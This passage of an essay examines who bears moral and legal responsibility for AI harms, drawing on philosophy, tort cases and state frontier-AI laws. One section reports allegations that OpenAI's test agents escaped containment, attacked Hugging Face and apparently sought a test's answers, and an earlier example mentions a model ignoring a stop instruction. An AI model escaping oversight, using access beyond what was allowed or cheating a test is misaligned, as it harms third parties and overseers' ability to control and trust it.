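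Griffin's interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, and people who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn about people who care less. In 2023 they sat in on meetings at a technology organisation, took notes on about 22 hours of work and interviewed five employees. The organisation had staff who supported responsible AI and had written templates for assessing risks, but most of the data scientists saw little reason to use them. One data scientist skipped the questions on fairness and validation. One team filled in the forms after the work was done, to show its clients that it had complied. This matches an older finding in *This is Just a Prototype*, where developers felt most responsible for tasks such as fixing bugs and meeting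 project goals. They also had ethical worries, but thought them irrelevant to their current work.

Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of them without any special interest in responsible AI. Some read ordinary stories about AI harms, while others read vivid, surprising ones that a language model had written to fit their own work. One such story described a maintenance system that neglects the lift used by a building's only disabled employee. Those who read the vivid stories spent ten times as long looking for harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone went on to build a safer product. But if a story can help developers see so much more, then some of their ignorance about harms is easy for them or their employers to remedy and is therefore, on Thompson's view, a poor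 excuse.

More recent work suggests that the question troubles practitioners too. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They list assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society as one of the four main difficulties people face in making sense of the technology.

### The argument of *Excuses, excuses*

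Griffin, Green and Welie draw on such studies in *Excuses, excuses* to argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI, yet companies and the public hardly treat them as people who make moral choices. As a result, developers can work without thinking about their responsibilities, a situation the article calls morally unjustifiable.

*‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, Devdiscourse's news summary of the article, lists four excuses that developers give. They say that they answer only for the intended use of a system, that they could not have known how people would use it, that their employer made them do it, or that the harm was inevitable. The replies are similar to Thompson's. A developer who can foresee misuse should at least design against it. Even under orders, developers often have some freedom in setting a model's parameters and thresholds.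 And if a harm is inevitable, they have reason to prepare for it.

The reply to the excuse of ignorance is less convincing. It holds that developers are in the best position to anticipate misuse because they select and refine the data. That may be true of someone who builds a whole system for a known customer, but the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often worked on parts of systems. An engineer can tell a good deal from the data about what a model has learned, but not who will buy it.

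The other part of the argument uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency, for which Devdiscourse gives three conditions. People must see themselves as more than their roles, belong to a community with which they can discuss their choices, and work somewhere that lets them act on their judgement. By the article's account, developers meet the first condition, though Devdiscourse adds that some in the 12 studies under review had never seriously considered the effects of their code. The other two are more often missing. Many developers had few trusted colleagues to consult, worked to tight deadlines or feared retaliation if they raised concerns.

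However, this finding could also count in developers' favour. If people need a community and a decent workplace to act as full moral agents, developers without them seem less blameworthy. The best reply is that these conditions come in degrees. A developer who sees that a model could hurt people, but has nobody to discuss it with, is worse placed than a surgeon who can consult an ethics committee. She still knows about the danger, though, so she keeps some responsibility. Her employer, which could have given her someone to talk to, becomes more responsible for what follows.

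### How far lack of power excuses

A junior engineer could fairly object that all this expects too much of her. She does not choose the product, the deadline or the customers, and if she refuses a task, her manager will give it to a colleague. Griffin's figures may overstate such an engineer's power, since Maastricht University describes the people Griffin interviewed as high-level developers. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* also warns against explaining developers' conduct only by a failure to recognise their own ethical agency, because competition and institutions also affect what they do.

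Griffin accepts part of the objection. She thinks that legal responsibility should lie with the companies that deploy AI or their chief executives, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. She says developers have few options. They can quit, blow the whistle and perhaps end their careers, quietly do the job badly, or claim that an unethical request is technically impossible. Doing the job badly may prevent some harm, but it hides the developer's objection from anyone who might have acted on it.

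Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, who found that a model sometimes ignored an instruction to stop, is junior and cannot block the release. She is then not to blame for the release itself, but lack of power would not excuse her for keeping quiet, because she could still tell the safety lead what she had found. If the lead ignores her, she can try the lead's manager. Whether she must go further depends on what is at stake. It would be harsh to expect her to give up her career over some lost files, but much less so if the model could help someone poison a water supply.

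An engineer's pay and job prospects also affect how believable it is when she says she had no choice. Many of the developers Griffin interviewed could have found another job without much trouble, which makes that claim harder to believe from them than from most employees. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job has a better excuse.

When lack of power does excuse someone, responsibility usually falls on whoever arranged the work that way. Thompson therefore proposes that organisations appoint named people to monitor how they divide up decisions and to make or recommend changes. If those people neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved.

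Suitable overseers are also hard to find. Thompson wants them to be independent and to know the organisation well, but such knowledge often comes from friends on the inside. They have to look at individuals, too. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson complains that anyone redesigning the agencies would not have learned from this who had failed to share information or which posts to change. An overseer at an AI company would likewise need to know who received the engineer's warning and why it never reached the person signing the release.

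## Whether unpredictable AI leaves nobody responsible

The engineer who found that a model sometimes ignored an instruction to stop could have warned somebody. But an AI system can also fail in a way that nobody noticed beforehand. Its developers may then say that the machine did it and that no human is responsible. The best-known argument for this view comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher. In *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), he reasons roughly as follows:

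1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could know how it would behave.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack this control and knowledge for some of what the machines do.
3. So it is unfair to hold any of these people responsible for those actions.

### The lift on the 34th floor

Matthias takes premise 1 from ordinary practice. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. Sometimes neither has enough control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame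 and society bears the loss.

To support premise 2, Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Better engineering would not remove such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. A human cannot always supervise it either, since it may work too fast or have information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

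However, the argument depends on how much a person has to know to be responsible. The manufacturer could not have predicted that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have predicted that the lifts would sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, saying that statistics about how well most lifts perform are no guarantee against errors. But people often have to answer for risks they know only as statistics. A brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will explode can't escape responsibility by saying it didn't know which one. If premise 1 requires only that people could foresee the *kind* of harm, it is much more plausible, but then premise 2 is true of far fewer machines.

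### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

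The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, she didn't control the choice. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be held responsible either, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but don't fully understand what they are doing.

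Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody could be held responsible for what it does. A company that accepted this reasoning would have an argument against releasing its product, rather than a defence for having released it. But Sparrow's requirement comes from the ethics of war, and people do accept some accidents in civilian life that are nobody's fault.

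Sparrow also concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that its behaviour is hard to predict, then using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and accepts responsibility by giving the order. Sparrow thinks that truly autonomous weapons would differ from artillery in some further way, but he leaves the nature of the difference "somewhat mysterious". Until somebody explains the difference, a business that uses an unpredictable AI system looks more like the artillery officer.

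### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of the things that can go missing:

- A *culpability gap* occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm, as when several people's actions and an automated driving system combine to cause a crash that none of them could have predicted.
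- A *moral accountability gap* occurs when people can no longer explain their own decisions, such as a doctor who relies on diagnostic software and cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- A *public accountability gap* occurs when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, for example because the real choices now lie with programmers at a private supplier.
- An *active responsibility gap* is forward-looking. It occurs when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

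Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Trade secrecy can hide the workings of a predictable program, and large organisations had the problem of many hands long before AI. The fourth gap can also arise without unpredictability, as when a manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on people's privacy are not her concern.

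The division also shows why one remedy rarely closes every gap. Software that explains its output could help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make the manager care about privacy. A law that made companies pay for every accident would give victims compensation but no explanation of what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that new technology or new law will be enough by itself.

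### Choosing to release something unpredictable

A zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage doesn't know whom the tiger will bite and can't control it once it is out. Nobody would excuse him on those grounds, because he had complete control over the cage. Similarly, a company controls whether it releases an unpredictable AI model, and it usually has months to decide.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply in another footnote, where he says the manufacturer of the lifts might be responsible for selling them if the manual did not properly warn about the dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He is right that it is a different point, but for many victims it is the more important one. He has since turned his attention to the companies, and The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling businesses like Google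 and Apple.

The reply works only if the decision to release the system was wrong. Suppose a hospital carefully tests a diagnostic system, finds that it saves many more patients than it harms, and adopts it. A patient then dies because of a strange error that no test had revealed. The hospital controlled the decision to use the system, but that decision was good, so the death may still be nobody's fault.

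Two other philosophers, Simpson and Müller, think society can live with such cases. They point out, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept it for AI if its makers kept the risk as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question. Reasonable standards of care exist for bridges, but people disagree about whether anyone can set similar standards for AI.

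### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Bernard Williams discussed the special regret that a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. David Enoch later argued that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can, and should, make himself responsible by an act of will.

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes a related proposal by Elinor Mason about biases that people cannot fully control. Someone who values a relationship has a reason to take responsibility for the effects of her bias, even if she had no control over it and didn't know she was doing wrong. Similarly, a chief executive could say that an accident with her company's AI was the company's doing, which would give the victims somebody to question.

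But she might refuse to take responsibility. Mason thinks nobody has a moral duty to do so, and that the reason to do it comes from personal relationships, which a company seldom has with the strangers its products injure. Mason also limits the idea to a person's own actions, and it is unclear whether a model's behavior counts as the company's action. Some critics add that people can't create responsibility just by announcing it. Even if they can, they may face few consequences for doing so, like the politicians Thompson describes who accept "full responsibility" to cut an inquiry short.

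### Kiener's argument that too many people are responsible

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that the lorry driver was responsible from the start. He proposes a principle of *strict moral answerability*, under which people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything they should have. The word "strict" comes from law, where it means that fault is not required. Strict liability can lead to punishment or damages, but strict answerability requires only an answer, and the driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

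The argument starts from Gardner's claim that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver likewise had a duty to guard against hitting anyone. Now that he has hit a child, he should do the next best thing, which includes telling the parents what happened, assuring them that he was careful and acknowledging his part in the death. Calling it bad luck that had nothing to do with him would wrong them again.

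Kiener admits this argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what people owe one another after such accidents. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this accident reflects no judgement that the driver would defend or revise.

If Kiener is right, AI does not leave too few people responsible. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had duties to guard against crashes,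 so both must answer for it. The same goes for any testers, designers, safety consultants and regulators who contributed.

Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility is not a pie, so each person's share does not shrink when more people are involved. Someone who contributed little is still answerable, though her obligation to answer may be weaker and it may be right to question others first.

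This *responsibility abundance* is a problem because nobody can question everyone who worked on a complex AI system, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He proposes combining strict answerability with taking responsibility. Everyone involved is already answerable, so a person who steps forward only gives others permission to hold her answerable, which lets them do so without treating her unfairly.

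For the victim, however, an abundance of responsible people could be much the same as a responsibility gap. Forty people may owe her an explanation, but she may not get one if none of them volunteers. Any explanation she does get may also contain little, because Kiener allows that a person who is clearly not at fault can sometimes just say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

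Another of Kiener's examples shows how much depends on luck. A fault in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but if it hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener concludes that only Dan must answer for the crash, since Carol's system did not cause it. She could still have to answer for building a faulty backup. Anyone trying to prevent the next crash would want to question her too.

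Some critics will say there is still nobody to blame. Kiener replies that once people have a fair practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why they would also need blame, except where the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that AI causes them or makes things significantly worse, because the practice of blaming people was already flawed. On this view, the people behind AI and their agendas matter more than how hard the machines are to control.

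Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will have less reason to be careful. Kiener says that a practice of answering encourages diligence, so the disagreement is partly empirical. But a company whose lawyers can draft an acceptable explanation may need a stronger incentive.

### What the law does with the excuse

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a simple version of the excuse. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada's policy, stated on another page of the website, was not to give the discount after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt's claim.

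Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

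The decision does not bind other courts, and it has little bearing on harms that are hard to foresee. Any company that puts a chatbot on its website can expect it to get some policies wrong. Air Canada therefore lost for ordinary carelessness, and the tribunal didn't need to decide whether anyone would be liable for an error that no reasonable company could have expected.

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has been in force since January 2026 and covers every party from the company that trained a model to the shop that put it on its website.

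However, the section removes only one defence. A defendant can still bring evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was at fault, which matters under comparative fault rules that divide damages between parties. The section also doesn't make anyone liable, so the injured person still has to prove their case.

The statute therefore rejects Matthias's conclusion but still lets defendants rely on one of his premises. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it. But it can argue that nobody in its position could have expected an agent of this kind to delete files, which is close to the lift manufacturer's argument. Judges will have to decide when evidence that a harm was unforeseeable amounts to the forbidden defence. They will probably also have to decide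 how precisely a company needs to foresee a harm, and the answer will matter more to most defendants than the ban itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder test than a chatbot's mistake about fares, because the agents did something their makers plainly did not want. Both companies accept the outline of what happened. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said in a report on 26 August that experimental models taking part in cybersecurity evaluations had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

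California alleges in its complaint that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua. Hugging Face said its own investigation indicated that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test, which would mean they were trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI was running.

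The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, also blames OpenAI for the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It says that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet ruled on whether these claims are true.

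The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua, it wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a group of 15 demanding transparency about the incident.

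If the allegations are true, Matthias's argument gives OpenAI little defence. The company may not have been able to predict that hundreds of agents would attack this particular website. But it chose the models, the safeguards, the test environment and the monitoring, and to be responsible it only had to foresee that agents with advanced hacking skills might escape and use them on somebody. According to the complaint, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that it knew of the general danger, but not that it knew of weaknesses in its own test environment. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack would be much better evidence that it knew of those weaknesses.

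The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports the further allegation that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A company that has lost control dozens of times has little reason to be surprised when it happens again. But the total doesn't show how much OpenAI knew when the agents reached Hugging Face, because the complaint also says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after July. To determine what OpenAI knew by then, a court would need to know when each incident took place and when OpenAI found out about it.

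If the state is right about the gap between 80 and 27, nothing in Matthias explains it. People at OpenAI decided what to publish, and unpredictable software does not excuse that decision. Nor would it excuse misleading the public about safety practices, as California alleges OpenAI did. California could therefore win this part of its case even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

On Kiener's account, OpenAI must answer for the attack whether or not it was at fault, because it ran the test and had a duty to keep the test from harming others. Even Hugging Face, the victim, might owe its customers an explanation, because it had a duty to protect their data and a weakness in its systems helped the agents get in. The explanation could be short, since *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the weakness was previously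 unknown.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly a complaint about fairness, and it resembles Kiener's point that picking a few people out of many can be arbitrary. But Kiener was writing about people who contributed to the same harm, and the other labs had no part in this attack. If they have had similar incidents, that could be a reason to investigate them too.

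The reply also fits badly with a claim that nobody could have seen the attack coming. Boone reports that in July OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". If every major lab had identified the danger by then, the attack was foreseeable, even if it was the first of its kind. OpenAI could answer that the labs recognised the problem only afterwards, or that they knew about it but had no reliable way to prevent it. The second answer might show that OpenAI was as careful as its competitors. But if OpenAI knew it could not reliably contain its models, it would still have to explain why it went ahead with the test.

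## Whether obeying the rules is enough

A company whose product has hurt someone may argue that it was as careful as its competitors, or that it did everything the law required. American courts treat both as evidence in the company's favour, but neither is usually enough to win the case.

### Radios on tugboats

The best-known case on industry custom is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, because a receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. He thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a new device, and wrote that some precautions are "so imperative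 that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Hand accepted that common practice is reasonable in most cases. A later opinion excerpted on vLex, a legal database, interprets his judgment as letting courts override an industry's custom only when later technology shows the custom to be negligent. Even this narrow reading gives AI developers little protection, because a safeguard that nobody could build last year may be cheap today. But Hand's argument applies only when a safeguard is available to buy, so it can't show that a lab was careless for lacking one that nobody has invented.

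The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American tort law, treats breaking a safety law differently from obeying one. Under section 14, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under section 16, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the person should have taken further precautions, unless those precautions would have required breaking the law.

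In *Blasing v. P. R*, on vLex, the court said that complying with a statute does not rule out negligence. The vapour from a chemical remover had caught fire. The user had read the labels on the cans but did not know that the vapour could burn. The court upheld a jury's finding that the manufacturer and the distributor had been negligent in their warnings.

Legislators write safety rules in advance and for a whole industry, so the rules can't allow for everything a particular company knows. If children are climbing out of a broken-down school bus, a driver who passes at exactly the speed limit is still driving carelessly.

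### A drug label and a balloon catheter

A legislature can decide that compliance is enough. In the United States, Congress can do this through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, including the state law under which injured people usually sue. Geistfeld (2014) notes in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* that many scholars consider the doctrines connecting statutes to such lawsuits muddled, which he blames on a mistaken focus on each statute's purpose. Two Supreme Court cases, decided a year apart, show how much can depend on Congress's wording.

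Diana Levine, a musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine and was injected with an anti-nausea drug by a method that risked getting it into an artery. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. When she sued the drug's maker, Wyeth, the company argued that it was not liable because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and that under federal law "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times." The court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially when new risks emerged after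 sale.

The court ruled the other way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's artery. By eight votes to one, it held that the patient could not sue over the design, testing or labelling of a device that met the federal requirements. Patients could still sue a company that had broken them. Federal law on medical devices barred states from adding to the federal safety requirements or imposing different ones. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this class of device, and after approval a manufacturer needed permission to make changes that affected safety.

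Another difference is that Wyeth could improve its label at once, while Medtronic needed the FDA's approval to redesign its catheter. It seems fair to expect more from a company with more freedom to act. But *Riegel* is about lawsuits and doesn't settle whether obeying the rules is morally enough. If an engineer at Medtronic had discovered that the catheters were bursting more often than the FDA knew, she should have told somebody, whether or not a jury could award damages.

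### The Illinois liability shield

Device makers got their protection in return for a demanding review. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed a bill that would have protected developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in return for much less. The bill was a *liability shield*, a rule that protects a party from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions.

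According to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) adds that the developer would have to publish both before releasing the model. The bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled".

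Under these thresholds, the shield would protect a careless developer whose model killed 100 people, but if the model killed 90, the victims' families could sue as usual.

A developer would also count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or signed an agreement with a federal agency that satisfied certain conditions. The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. A sensible reason for such clauses is that writing the same documents for three governments does not make a company's work safer. But the summary mentions only that a developer would have to agree to the European requirements, not that it would have to prove it had kept them.

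OpenAI supported the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company told Wired the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

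The legal scholars Munis interviewed also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused a disaster intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

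The bill would also have given developers a reason not to look for dangers. Roughly, someone is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they should have known about it. Suppose one developer finds in testing that its model can help people make nerve gas and releases it anyway, while another never runs the test. A court might well call the first developer reckless, but the second could say it was only negligent and keep the liability shield. A published protocol that promised such tests would make that defense harder, but each developer would write its own protocol.

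A defender of the bill could answer that lawsuits do little to prevent disasters on this scale, because no company could pay for the worst of them. This is a serious argument for regulation, but a weak reason to give up lawsuits in return for two published documents. The senators never voted on the bill. They extended the committee deadline three times, and on 22 May 2026 it went back to the Assignments Committee, the last action the Illinois General Assembly lists.

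### What Illinois enacted

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Latham & Watkins client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

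The new element is a yearly audit. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it may restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

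SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins list these differences:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
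| Time to report other serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard. Unlike the shield in SB 3444, this route requires developers to meet comparable obligations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

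Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so an injured person cannot sue under it. But neither law firm mentions any protection from ordinary negligence claims, so under section 16 a clean audit would only be evidence that the company took care. The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

### What a regulator can find out

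According to premise 3 of the argument for a leftover duty, regulators cannot fully meet a company's duty because they know less than the company does. The state laws support this premise in several ways.

State officials will often learn of a danger late. Illinois gives a developer up to 72 hours to report most serious incidents, and the developer must first notice them. If OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the victim, as California alleges, a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have heard even later. Companies must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, and large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These documents could alert officials earlier, but only to dangers the company has already found.

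Regulators also depend on companies for information that the law does not always require them to disclose. Illinois law counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that existing law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked their frontier models or hostile forces exploited them.

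Audits will help with disclosure, but an auditor under SB 315 measures a company against a framework that the company wrote. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, says in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could promise to do four things and do them all, and an evaluator could confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He wants outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release. The industry group TechNet had the opposite worry. It told legislators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because there were no national standards to apply.

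However, a legislature can give a regulator more power than this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, so it doesn't have to take a company's word for what the model can do. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

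The European system still leaves a good deal to developers. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to approve a general-purpose model before release. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks themselves, and those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice write their own safety frameworks, including the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them with fines. A developer that waited for the regulator to act during that year would have been neglecting a legal duty.

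It is too early to know how often or how well the AI Office will use its enforcement powers. But with these powers, a regulator does not always have to depend on what companies choose to tell it, so the claim that regulators "cannot" carry the duty is too strong if it means that they always must. A regulator with enough staff and access could take over much of the checking. It still would not see every warning an engineer sends to her manager, whereas the company can act on such a warning the same day.

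### Who may decide what risk the public bears

Even a company that knows more than its regulator can object that it has no right to set the standard itself. Safety rules usually protect some people and disadvantage others. Testing a medical AI model for another year might prevent some wrong diagnoses, but it would delay help for other patients. A legislature can hear from both groups and answer to them at the next election, but patients can't vote out a company's executives. On this view, once the legislature has decided, a company that obeys has done its duty, and one that insists on its own stricter standard is governing people without their consent.

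Justice Scalia raised a similar concern about juries in *Riegel*. A jury sees the patient a device injured, but the patients it helped are not in court. An expert agency can consider both. Fairness is also a concern, because if obeying the rules is never enough, a company cannot know in advance what would be.

These are good reasons for legislatures to make decisions about particular risks and for companies to respect a regulator's decisions, but they are weaker reasons for a company to take every risk the law allows. A factory that puts much less of a chemical into a river than the law allows isn't governing anybody. Companies also regularly decline to sell things, often just because they would make no money, and nobody thinks they need a mandate to do so. The objection is stronger when one company controls something that many people badly need, because withholding it is then also a use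 of power.

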